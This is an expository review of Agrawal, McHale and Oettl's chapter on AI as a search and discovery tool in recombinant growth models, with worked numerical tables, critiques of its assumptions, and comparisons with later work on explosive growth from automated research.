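# Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's "Finding Needles in Haystacks": AI as a search tool for science, and what it implies for economic growth

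## The problem the chapter set out to model

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019), Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl mathematically model how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect economic growth by changing the way researchers make discoveries. On their account, most new ideas combine old ones. There are a huge number of possible combinations and nearly all of them are useless, so the useful ones are hard to find. Software that predicts which combinations are worth trying could speed up discovery, which could in turn raise productivity growth.

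All three authors study innovation. When the chapter came out, Agrawal held a chair in entrepreneurship at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, McHale was an economics professor and dean at the National University of Ireland in Galway, and Oettl taught strategy and innovation at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

The book that contains the chapter began as a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb organised it in Toronto on 13 and 14 September 2017, and invited about 30 economists to propose a research agenda for the next twenty years. "Finding Needles in Haystacks" was not on the programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). It probably grew out of discussion at the conference, because Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in the book's *Introduction* that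 they included a few papers that had not been presented but took up ideas from the general discussion. A draft by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) is dated November 2017. The NBER working paper by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) followed in April, and the University of Chicago Press published the final text in May 2019 as chapter 5 of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*. The paper's introduction hardly changed between versions, apart from a passage added in 2018 to identify the standard equation the authors started from.

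### Plenty of combinations, slower growth

The chapter starts from a disagreement about the prospects for growth. Optimists argue that a growing stock of knowledge should never run short of things to try, because ideas can be combined in so many ways. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500, even before counting combinations of three or more.

Pessimists point to the record, especially that of total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantity of labour and capital. Economists use its growth as a rough measure of technological progress. Agrawal and colleagues take their American figures from Robert Gordon's 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The last column below shows how long productivity would take to double at each growth rate.

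| Period | Growth of US total factor productivity per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% | 37 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% | 122 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 68 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% | 174 |

The recovery after 1994 coincided with the information technology boom and lasted about as long. The slowdown is worse than the table shows, because the number of research workers was growing exponentially over the same period. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors reported in 2017 that the productivity of research itself had been falling, both in the aggregate and in transistors, health care and agriculture.

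None of this refutes the optimists' arithmetic, but the number of possible combinations doesn't show how many are useful or how hard they are to find. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl therefore need to explain why useful combinations have become harder to find, and they draw on two explanations.

One explanation is "fishing out", the view held by Tyler Cowen and Gordon that researchers took the easy ideas first and that those remaining are harder to find. The other is the "burden of knowledge", which Benjamin Jones described in 2009. Anyone who wants to advance a field must first learn enough of what is already known, and that body of knowledge keeps growing. Researchers therefore study for longer and specialise more narrowly, and then need colleagues to supply the knowledge they lack. Agrawal and his co-authors cite the rising age at which people receive PhDs and the growing size of research teams.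 Both trends fit the theory, but team size is weaker evidence than it looks, because cheaper communication would also produce larger teams. The chapter also cites work on how precursors of the internet affected collaboration between researchers.

They also describe more ordinary obstacles. Knowledge spreads poorly over distance, it often passes between people who know each other, and institutions can make it easier or harder to access.

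How much AI can help depends on which explanation is right. A tool that finds relevant papers for researchers eases the burden of knowledge, but it doesn't change the number of good ideas left to discover.

### What the standard equation leaves out

Growth theorists usually summarize all of this with an idea production function, an equation that relates the flow of new ideas to the number of researchers and the knowledge stock, or the total of existing ideas. In one of the two main versions, the Romer form, from Paul Romer's 1990 model, new ideas rise in proportion to the knowledge stock. In the other, the Jones form, they rise less than in proportion. It comes from a 1995 revision by Charles Jones (a different Jones from the one who wrote about the burden of knowledge).

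The difference determines whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers working from a stock of 1,000 ideas produce 20 new ones in a year, so knowledge grows by 2 percent. If the stock reaches 4,000 and the number of researchers stays at 100, they produce 80 ideas a year in the Romer form, and growth is still 2 percent. In a Jones form where new ideas rise with the square root of the stock, they produce only 40, and growth falls to 1 percent. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, it would take 200 of them to restore the old rate. Long-run growth in the Jones form therefore depends on a research workforce that keeps expanding, which fits the American figures much better.

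Both forms treat existing ideas as a single input for producing new ones, and neither represents how researchers choose which ideas to combine. An economist who wanted to study how a better search tool affects growth would have no obvious place to include the tool.

Martin Weitzman had tried to fill that gap in a 1998 paper, "Recombinant Growth". He modelled research on plant breeding. Researchers cross two existing ideas, keep the occasional hybrid that turns out well, and add it to the stock for further crossing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a recent model in the same tradition, repeats his example of Thomas Edison, who described reaching the idea of electric lighting for homes by combining his own "electric candle" with the existing gas distribution network. Weitzman found that there are eventually more candidate ideas than anyone can work through. Growth is then limited by people's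 ability to turn candidates into something usable, and no longer by their ability to think of them.

That result is convenient for anyone interested in AI, because a machine that sorts candidates would act on the step that holds growth back. Agrawal and colleagues regret that growth theory had not properly absorbed it. They offer little argument for why this happened, but they quote a survey Charles Jones wrote in 2005. Jones found Weitzman's combinatorial calculations "fascinating and suggestive" and called the usual equation elegant, while conceding that "we have little reason to believe it is correct". Theorists, then, knew about the combinations but kept using a form that was easy to handle. Agrawal and colleagues compromise by building their function from combinations but designing it to settle into the familiar form in the long run, which lets them use the rest of Jones's 1995 model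 unchanged.

### Search and discovery

Agrawal and his co-authors classify AI as a meta technology, a technology for producing new knowledge, like the microscope and X-ray crystallography before it. The term is narrower than Romer's "meta idea", an idea that helps people produce and pass on other ideas, because meta ideas also include institutions such as patents and the peer review of grant applications. They have in mind deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Deep learning works out which features matter from the raw data, whereas earlier methods needed an expert to specify them. This is valuable where causes interact in ways nobody can write down in advance.

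In Agrawal's view, such a system makes predictions, using the information someone has to fill in information they lack. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), he gave translation as an example. Students learn a language's rules and exceptions, whereas a system trained on professionally translated documents predicts the Spanish version of a new English sentence. He also said that uses in drug discovery and materials science, which he and his co-authors had imagined in a 2018 book, had arrived faster than they expected.

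Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide the ways prediction can help a researcher into search and discovery. Search means accessing existing knowledge. An AI counts as a search technology if the relevant knowledge is growing too fast for a researcher or team to keep up with, and the AI predicts which pieces will be most relevant, usually from search terms. Discovery means combining knowledge into something new. An AI counts as a discovery technology if the number of possible combinations is exploding, and the AI predicts which of them will yield valuable new knowledge "across a large number of domains".

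Two companies illustrate the use of AI for search. Meta, a different company from Facebook's present parent, identified relevant scientific papers and tracked how ideas developed. The scientific literature grows by 8 to 9 percent a year, by the chapter's estimate, so it doubles every eight or nine years. The Chan-Zuckerberg Foundation had bought Meta and intended to offer its service free to researchers. BenchSci had the narrower purpose of helping scientists choose antibodies for experiments. Its software extracted reports of which antibodies had worked, which were scattered through millions of papers in no standard format.

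The authors chose Atomwise and Deep Genomics as their examples of discovery. Atomwise used deep learning to predict which molecules might make safe and effective drugs. Its system combined basic chemical features into more complex ones, and the company passed promising compounds on for further study. Deep Genomics predicted how natural or therapeutic changes to DNA would affect what happens inside a cell, and so which interventions were worth testing.

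The examples fit the definitions less closely than Agrawal, McHale and Oettl acknowledge. They say that both discovery companies meet both conditions, but they leave out the requirement about a large number of domains when they apply the test, and each company worked in a single area of biomedicine. Deep learning as a method plausibly meets that requirement, but a firm that sells drug candidates does not. The authors also give no figures for how much the four products raised anyone's output, so the examples explain the two categories without showing that either kind of tool speeds up research.

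Atomwise's later history also suggests that much work remains between a good prediction and a drug. The company spent its first decade on hundreds of partnerships before turning to drugs of its own, as Endpoints News reported in *'Faster isn't better'*. In April 2024 it named its first development candidate, a compound against the immune-signalling protein TYK2, and aimed to apply in the second half of that year for permission to begin human trials. The founding chief executive, Abraham Heifets, then left after a dozen years. His successor, Steve Worland, took over what Endpoints News called a "pared-down company" in *Atomwise, a once high-flying AI startup, taps biotech vet as CEO*. Atomwise filed for a trademark on the name Numerion Labs in October 2025, according to Gleanmark's *NUMERION LABS Trademark*. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists the business under that name as active, with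 a team of 67, in *Numerion Labs*.

Agrawal has interests of his own in the start-up world. He founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for science-based start-ups, which helped to fund the 2017 conference. The 2018 working paper includes a notice that at least one author had disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship. In the April 2025 statement on his NBER page, Agrawal reported that the Lab paid him as its director and that he held shares in a number of technology companies. He names none of the four firms in that statement or in the one on his own site, Agrawal's *Disclosure*. Someone who runs a start-up programme will naturally use start-ups as examples, and the model does not depend on these four succeeding.

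### Helping researchers or replacing workers

Unlike this chapter, most new economic work on AI and growth in 2017 studied what happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled AI as displacing workers from existing tasks while creating new tasks for them. At the Toronto conference, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as capital replacing labour in a widening range of tasks, and concluded that growth may depend on whatever remains essential and hard to improve.

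Agrawal, McHale and Oettl keep the existing division of labour, in which people do the research. AI changes how much existing knowledge each researcher can reach and how often the combinations they try succeed. The chapter therefore models better-equipped scientists and does not cover a world in which the scientists themselves are software.

The two approaches have since converged. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI performs a fraction of research tasks and people do the rest, and a discovery is less likely when the ideas it would connect are further apart. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) also uses a task-based model.

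Agrawal, McHale and Oettl name another conference paper as closest to their own. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and MIT's Scott Stern opened the Toronto meeting by asking whether deep learning is an "invention of a method of invention". The phrase comes from Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 studied hybrid corn, a breeding technique that let seed companies develop a suitable variety for each growing region. An invention of that kind can matter far more than a single product because its users apply it to produce further inventions. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern combined this idea with the concept of a general purpose technology, one that spreads through many sectors and changes how they operate. They suggested that deep learning might be both, although a technology can be one without the other. Functional MRI, for example, is a method of discovery with a narrow range of uses, while industrial robots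 are used widely but don't help anyone discover much.

Their evidence came from a database of scientific papers and patents in AI. According to the NBER conference abstract (2017), the database showed a strong shift since 2009 towards research that applies machine learning, and researchers outside the United States initially led a significant part of that shift. These counts show that scientists adopted the method, but a growth model needs evidence that scientists who use it discover more, which counts cannot provide. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb record in their introduction a further doubt from the discussant, Matthew Mitchell, that AI might be a very efficient method of imitation, in which case easier copying could call for stronger protection of intellectual property.

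Cockburn, Henderson and Stern described their paper as an exploratory essay. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl offered their model as "a suggested formalization" of the essay's key idea.

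## How the model works, with numbers

Agrawal and colleagues build their idea production function starting with the individual researcher. They work out how many ideas one person can access, how many combinations those ideas allow, and how many discoveries the combinations yield. Then they add up the discoveries of all researchers.

### From ideas to discoveries

Let A be the stock of knowledge. One researcher can reach A^φ ideas, where φ (knowledge access) lies between 0 and 1. These include ideas the researcher can look up as well as those they already know. If φ is 0.5, a researcher reaches 10 ideas when the stock is 100, and 100 ideas when the stock is 10,000. The number of ideas within reach rises tenfold, but their share of the stock falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, which is how the model represents the burden of knowledge.

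A combination can include or leave out each idea within reach, so 10 ideas allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. In general, A^φ ideas allow 2^(A^φ) combinations. The count for 10 ideas includes the ten single ideas and the empty set, which combine nothing, but such cases become a negligible share of the total as the number of ideas grows. A researcher who can reach 100 ideas has about 10^30 combinations to choose from.

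Few of these are both useful and new. If Z is the number of combinations, the chapter's equation for the discoveries one researcher makes in a period is:

discoveries per researcher = β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

The discovery parameter β multiplies the result. The complexity parameter θ, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how strongly discoveries respond to extra combinations. When θ is 1, discoveries rise almost in proportion to the number of combinations. When θ is 0, the formula would divide zero by zero, but as θ shrinks towards 0 it approaches β × ln Z, which equals β × ln 2 × A^φ. In that limit, discoveries are proportional to the number of ideas within reach, even though each extra idea doubles the number of combinations.

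Some researchers make the same discovery as others, so L researchers count as only L^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, for example, 100 researchers produce as much as 10 would without duplication. The full equation is:

new ideas per period = β × L^λ × (2^(θ × A^φ) − 1) / θ

The table shows new ideas per period when the stock is 100 and β × L^λ equals 1.

| θ | φ = 0.5 (1,024 combinations) | φ = 0.6 (about 59,000 combinations) |
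|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 484 |

Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lets each researcher reach 58 percent more ideas. Discoveries also rise by 58 percent at θ = 0, but they rise almost eightfold at θ = 0.5, so better access and better prediction reinforce each other. From a baseline of 6.9 discoveries, raising φ to 0.6 alone adds about 4 and raising θ to 0.2 alone adds about 8, but doing both adds 33.

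These values are illustrative, because the chapter contains no estimate of θ. The chart in the 2017 draft by Agrawal and colleagues also uses a stock of 100, with 50 researchers, but it sets φ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A researcher then reaches between 1.6 and 4 ideas, too few to produce many combinations. The authors also assume that the stock is large enough for a higher θ to raise discoveries, and give a minimum size. They don't need this assumption, because in the formula discoveries rise with θ whenever there is more than one combination. At φ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1 the minimum would be 208 ideas, yet the table shows discoveries rising with θ at a stock of 100.

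The parameter θ depends on what nature permits, since some combinations could never work, and on how hard the workable ones are to find, which is the part AI affects. It also depends on the path research has taken, because some directions end in technological dead ends. Because θ combines all three, the model can't be used to tell whether a world is running out of good ideas or is bad at finding them.

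*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) offers a loose parallel. In its model, researchers test many combinations and use only the best. If the quality of combinations follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding ones are very rare, the best one found improves with the logarithm of the number tested. This resembles the case where θ = 0. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which outstanding ones are more common, the best one improves with a power of that number, much as discoveries do when θ is positive. The parallel is loose because Jones tracks the quality of the best idea, while Agrawal and his co-authors count discoveries.

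### Growth in the long run

Dividing new ideas by the existing stock gives the growth rate of knowledge. At θ = 0 it is:

growth rate = β × ln 2 × L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

A larger stock lowers this rate and more researchers raise it. The rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel, so that λ times the growth rate of researchers equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. In the long run the number of researchers grows as fast as the population, at rate n. The steady-state growth rate is therefore:

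steady-state growth = λ × n / (1 − φ)

The rest of the economy comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model. Each new idea is the design for an input that firms use in production, and in the long run output per person grows at the same rate as knowledge. If λ is 1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 2 percent a year when φ is 0.5 and 4 percent when φ is 0.75. If the population stops growing, long-run growth is zero in both cases.

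The reason for this dependence on population is simple, as Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains. People produce ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person rises with the number of researchers. (He also finds that American data fit a φ of about −2, far below the range that the chapter allows.)

### What AI changes

Agrawal and colleagues expect search tools to raise φ. Because φ appears in the steady-state formula, a higher φ permanently raises growth. It also raises the share of the workforce that goes into research.

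This result rests on the demanding assumption that a search tool's advantage keeps growing with the literature. To raise φ from 0.5 to 0.6, a tool must extend a researcher's reach by 58 percent when the stock is 100 and by 151 percent when it is 10,000. A tool that let everyone reach twice as many ideas, whatever the size of the stock, would leave φ unchanged. At θ = 0, it would double discoveries, just as doubling β would.

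A higher β raises growth only along the transition path back to the steady state. Suppose the economy is growing at 2 percent, with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent, when a new tool doubles β. If the share of people in research stays the same, growth in knowledge jumps to 4 percent, then drifts back to 2 percent as the stock of knowledge grows. Half of the extra growth remains after about 40 years, so this temporary effect could last for someone's whole career. The stock ends up four times as large as it would have been without the tool.

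Tools for discovery can also raise θ. Agrawal and his co-authors assume this gain is temporary, because as the stock of knowledge grows, the space to search becomes larger and more complex until it overwhelms any technology. They argue that as θ falls back to zero, the economy returns to its old growth rate, but with more knowledge than it would otherwise have had.

If θ instead stays at any positive value, growth eventually explodes. The next table compares θ = 0 with a constant θ of 0.05, both with φ = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers. In each case β is set so that growth starts at 2 percent.

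| Knowledge stock | Growth at θ = 0 | Growth at θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 2,100 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 40,000 | 0.1% | 12% |

With θ at 0.05, growth slows for a long time before it speeds up. The turning point comes near 2,100 ideas, which the economy takes about 260 years to reach. More generally, with a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates once φ × x exceeds 1 − e^(−x), where x = θ × ln 2 × A^φ. At φ = 0.5, this happens when x is about 1.59. (The chapter's equation for this growth rate mistakenly includes an extra ln 2, but this doesn't move the turning point.) The figure of 2,100 depends on what counts as one idea, so it isn't a forecast.

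Agrawal and colleagues rule this case out partly because unlimited growth would break any reasonable growth model. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones says their assumption is meant to prevent explosive growth. In a footnote to their later *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues call explosive growth "trivial" to produce in models of combinatorial search.

### How fast θ has to fall

The chapter's claim is that if θ falls to zero as the stock grows, the equation for new ideas settles into the Jones form. This doesn't follow. The derivation below is not in the chapter, but it uses only the equations above and a reader can check it in a few lines. With x again standing for θ × ln 2 × A^φ, the equation for new ideas becomes:

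new ideas per period = β × ln 2 × L^λ × A^φ × (e^x − 1) / x

Without the final fraction, this is the Jones form. The fraction is the gain from a positive θ, and it approaches 1 only if x approaches zero. Because x is θ multiplied by a term that grows with the knowledge stock A, θ has to fall faster than A^φ rises for that to happen. Agrawal and his co-authors take the limit by shrinking θ while holding the number of accessible ideas fixed, but in the growing economy they describe, both change at once.

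θ falls to zero in all four cases below. For φ = 0.5, the table shows how many times larger the flow of new ideas is than in the Jones form. The last column again assumes that λ is 1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Path of θ | θ at 1,000,000 ideas | Gain at 100 ideas | Gain at 10,000 | Gain at 1,000,000 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / A | 0.00001 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 2% |
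| 1 / A^(1/2) | 0.001 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2% |
| log2(A) / (4 × A^(1/2)) | 0.005 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 4% |
| 1 / A^(1/4) | 0.03 | 3.6 | 148 | 150 million | explodes |

The chapter's claim holds when θ equals 10 / A. When θ falls exactly as fast as A^φ rises, the gain stays at a constant multiple, which has the same effect as a higher β. When θ is 1 / A^(1/4), growth explodes even though θ falls toward zero.

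The 4 percent case has the general form θ = k × log2(A) / A^φ, where k is a positive constant, here one quarter. Then e^x equals A^k, and new ideas rise almost as fast as A^(φ + k). If φ + k is below 1, growth slowly approaches λ × n / (1 − φ − k). A discovery tool of this kind would eventually raise growth as much as a search tool that raised φ from 0.5 to 0.75.

Complexity plausibly overwhelms any technology eventually, but long-run growth depends on how quickly that happens, and the chapter gives no argument about speed. At a million ideas, θ is 0.001 in one case that leaves long-run growth at 2 percent and 0.005 in the case that doubles it. The two cases would be very hard to tell apart in real data.

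Better search also makes the condition harder to meet. If θ is 1 / A^(1/2), long-run growth is unaffected at φ = 0.5. If φ rises to 0.6, θ no longer falls fast enough and growth eventually explodes. With a fixed number of researchers, however, growth would start to accelerate only once there were about 360 million ideas.

The authors could repair the argument by assuming that θ × A^φ goes to zero, which is a stronger assumption than θ alone going to zero. *AI in Science* has the same gap. There, Agrawal and colleagues reuse the function for a team that can combine the whole stock, so θ has to fall faster than A rises.

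### Teams and rugged landscapes

Agrawal and his co-authors extend the model to teams whose members pool the ideas they can reach. With φ = 0.5, θ = 0.1, β = 1 and a stock of 100, two researchers working separately make 10 discoveries each, but as a team they can combine 20 ideas and make 30 discoveries. At θ = 0 they make 13.9 between them either way. To form a team, an entrepreneur must know every member, and η is the probability of knowing any one researcher. In the 2017 draft by Agrawal and colleagues, which uses 50 researchers, raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the average team from about 4.5 people to 8.3, but it increases total discoveries only if θ is positive. That result assumes that teammates know different things and that teams don't duplicate one another's discoveries. Without those assumptions, η matters even at θ = 0, because larger teams increase total discoveries if duplication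 between teams is the bigger problem and reduce them if overlap within teams is. Oddly, the number of teams is (1 + η) / η, or 11 at η = 0.1, however many researchers there are, so doubling the workforce doubles the average team size and creates no new teams.

The published chapter adds a possible foundation for θ, from Stuart Kauffman's work on "rugged landscapes". Each combination is a point on a landscape, and its height is its value. The landscape is rugged when the value of including one idea depends on many of the others, because neighbouring points can then have very different heights. Agrawal and colleagues imagine an innovator who starts from a combination that works and changes one element at a time. With 10 ideas within reach, the innovator has 10 neighbours to try out of 1,023 other combinations. The number of neighbours is proportional to A^φ, so purely local search corresponds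 to θ = 0, and they interpret a positive θ as the ability to search a larger fraction of the landscape. They don't derive θ from ruggedness, however, and searching a little more widely is not enough to produce a constant positive θ. An innovator who can also change two elements at once has another 45 combinations to try, and the total rises roughly with A^(2φ). If discoveries rise in proportion, the exponent in the Jones form doubles. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth in an economy with φ = 0.3 would rise from 1.4 percent to 2.5 percent. At φ = 0.5 the exponent would reach 1, which is the Romer form, and growth would keep speeding up for as long as the number of researchers kept rising.

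## Whether better search raises growth briefly, permanently or without limit

In 2019 Agrawal, McHale and Oettl allowed that growth could accelerate greatly. William Nordhaus had asked in 2015 whether information technology would cause an economic singularity, and thought it unlikely. They replied that a broad change in the idea production function offered another route to one.

By March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues had become more cautious. In *AI in Science*, they call explosive growth trivial to produce and consider only changes in the steady-state growth rate. They would call a rise from 2 to 4 percent a year transformational. They point out that even small lasting improvements in growth have been hard to achieve, and that AI will probably help some sectors much more than others, so the slower sectors will hold back overall growth. Still, after 50 years at 4 percent, income would be about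 2.6 times what it would have been at 2 percent.

### Why the same gain fades in 2019 and lasts in 2026

If a new tool doubles the productivity of research, growth in the 2019 model jumps from 2 to 4 percent and then gradually returns to 2 percent. In *AI in Science*, growth stays at 4 percent permanently because the later paper uses the Romer form, in which a larger knowledge stock doesn't slow growth.

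Agrawal and colleagues get this form by letting a research team combine the whole stock of ideas, whereas each researcher in the 2019 model could reach only A^φ of them. They say they chose strong assumptions to keep the model simple, and the permanent effect on growth follows from those assumptions.

Like Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, they also measure research productivity by the growth rate each researcher sustains. Bloom's team found that, on that measure, American research productivity halves about every 13 years. A tool that doubled it once would make up for 13 years of decline. To keep growth at 4 percent without hiring more scientists, AI would also have to stop the decline.

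The 2026 model is also more optimistic than the text around it because it calculates research productivity by multiplying productivity in four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. The authors warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back overall productivity, but in their model a tenfold improvement in design raises it tenfold, however slow testing remains.

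### Two routes to a growth explosion

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020, updated 2023), Trammell and Korinek show that if AI permanently raises θ above zero in the chapter's model, output becomes infinite in a finite time. They don't expect this to happen literally, since physics rules it out, but growth could follow such a path until land or energy ran short. Because growth isn't exploding now, they infer that θ is presumably zero today.

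That inference is weak, because an economy with a positive θ could look for centuries much like one that is running out of ideas. With θ fixed at 0.05 in the earlier example, growth slows for about 260 years before it starts to accelerate.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also consider a tool that keeps improving. A single rise in β affects growth only temporarily, but if AI raises β every year, it has the same effect as adding researchers every year. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and population growth of 1 percent, a β that also grows by 1 percent a year raises long-run growth from 2 to 4 percent. This is a more plausible case for lasting gains than a permanently positive θ, because it only requires AI to keep improving at a steady rate.

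Growth could also explode without θ if machines do the research themselves, a case the 2019 chapter leaves out. Trammell and Korinek analyse this case in the September 2025 revision of their 2023 NBER survey. They assume that people are still needed to produce goods, but that capital can replace them in research.

More knowledge then raises output, and higher output pays for more machines to do research. If knowledge rises by 1 percent, output and the number of machine researchers also rise by 1 percent, and the extra machines raise the flow of research by λ percent. But the larger stock of knowledge makes further growth (1 − φ) percent harder to achieve. Growth explodes if λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if the ratio in the table is above 1.

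| What the estimate covers | λ / (1 − φ) | Does automating research alone cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and co-authors) | about 1/3 | No |
| The same, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability (Ekerdt and Wu) | about 3/5 | No |
| AI software (Eth and Davidson) | above 1 | Yes |
| Semiconductors (Bloom and co-authors) | about 5 | Yes |

Under the estimate for the whole economy, automating research wouldn't even sustain exponential growth with a constant population. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. There could still be a rapid burst of growth first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers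 in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst might lead to machines that can do all other work too, in which case the acceleration would last.

They give several reasons why the ratio might be higher once machines do the research. One, from the 2019 chapter, is that people can consider only small combinations of ideas, and a large AI system might handle bigger ones. Developers could also run many copies of the most capable system, whereas expanding a human workforce means hiring less able people. The high estimates for chips and software need more caution, because they ignore whatever those industries gained from research elsewhere. Machine researchers may also need data that only real economic activity produces, in which case adding more researchers would eventually achieve little.

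*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes gains between industries. In its model, progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

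A feedback loop doesn't have to end that way. *AI in Science* depends on one, since new ideas add to the stock that researchers draw on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes such loops, which AI has had for a long time, from progress that keeps accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. A shortage of people, computing power or data could break the loop, although rising output might pay for more computing power and data.

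### How rare the best combinations are

The model in Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* can avoid explosive growth without assuming that θ falls to zero, because researchers use only the best combination they find. Suppose they can test all 2^N combinations of N ideas. If the values of the combinations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of Z combinations is worth about ln Z + 0.58. Since ln(2^N) is about 0.69N, the value of the best combination grows only linearly with the number of ideas.

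| Ideas | Combinations | Expected value of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 21.4 |

This limits the gains from better search. Each time AI lets researchers test a thousand times as many combinations, the value of the best one rises by about 6.9, no more than it would with ten extra ideas. The first thousandfold increase nearly doubles that value, and the next raises it by less than half.

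The result depends on assuming that the values of combinations follow an exponential distribution. Under a Pareto distribution in which the best combination improves with the square root of the number tested, testing a thousand times as many makes the best one about 32 times as valuable. The growth rate would then rise without limit as ideas accumulated, so long as researchers could test every combination. Which distribution fits better is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between drugs, materials and software.

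### What the Bloom estimate does to the model

Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and his co-authors estimate φ at about −2.1, well outside the chapter's range. A negative φ means that the growing stock of knowledge hinders further discovery more than it helps. A negative value makes little sense as a measure of access, because each researcher could then reach less than one idea.

If φ is −2.1, a one-time improvement in research has a much smaller effect than the chapter suggests. With λ = 1, the number of researchers has to grow by 6.2 percent a year to keep growth at 2 percent. If it does and a new tool doubles β, half of the extra growth is gone after 6.5 years, compared with 40 years at φ = 0.5. The knowledge stock ends up 25 percent larger instead of four times as large.

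A negative φ also prevents the explosion that a fixed θ would otherwise cause. The previous section showed that the chapter's equation approaches the Jones form if θ × A^φ goes to zero. When φ is negative, A^φ shrinks as knowledge grows, so the product goes to zero even if θ stays constant. At θ = 1, the highest value allowed, discoveries exceed the Jones form by 8.5 percent with a stock of 2 ideas and by 0.3 percent with a stock of 10.

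A good reply is that Bloom's estimate captures the total effect of existing knowledge on research, including both how many ideas researchers can reach and how many good ones they have used up. The chapter's φ is meant to cover only the first. If φ is 0.5, depletion must multiply discoveries by A^−2.6 to produce a combined exponent of −2.1.

Separating the two effects brings the explosion back, because 2^(θ × A^0.5) eventually grows faster than A^2.6 for any fixed positive θ. Suppose again that growth begins at 2 percent with 100 ideas, and that the number of researchers never changes. With θ at 0.05, growth first falls to about a millionth of its original rate, and the explosion comes after some 90 million years. With θ at 0.5, it comes after about 400 years. Neither of these times is in the papers, and both depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom's estimate therefore can't rule out an explosion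 unless θ is also known.

### Weak links

The tasks that AI doesn't improve may also keep growth slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If the least productive tasks limit total output, large gains won't come until machines do nearly all the tasks.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

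(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Cognitive labour accounts for roughly a third of GDP. With σ = 0.5, automating all of it raises output by 50 percent, a figure Agrawal and colleagues cite from Jones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer σ = 0.3, which gives a gain of about 19 percent, although their paper prints 18. With σ = 0.75, output more than triples. These are one-time gains, and they exclude the effect of any new ideas the automated workers might produce.

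Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation spreads gradually through both production and research. In their January 2026 draft, output was 4 percent above its previous trend after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. Agrawal and colleagues quote those figures, but Jones and Tonetti replaced them in their March draft. They now find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, output would be 13 percent above trend in 2060 and growth would be only 2.5 percent a year in 2075.

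The March draft also has a much faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are probably too early. The draft includes a warning that the numbers may change, and they seem to have changed again. In July, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cited a version in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expected at least 30 percent, because he expects automation sooner than Jones does.

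Both scenarios use a φ of −2, close to Bloom's estimate, so a negative φ doesn't prevent explosive growth through automation. Ideas make machines more productive, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

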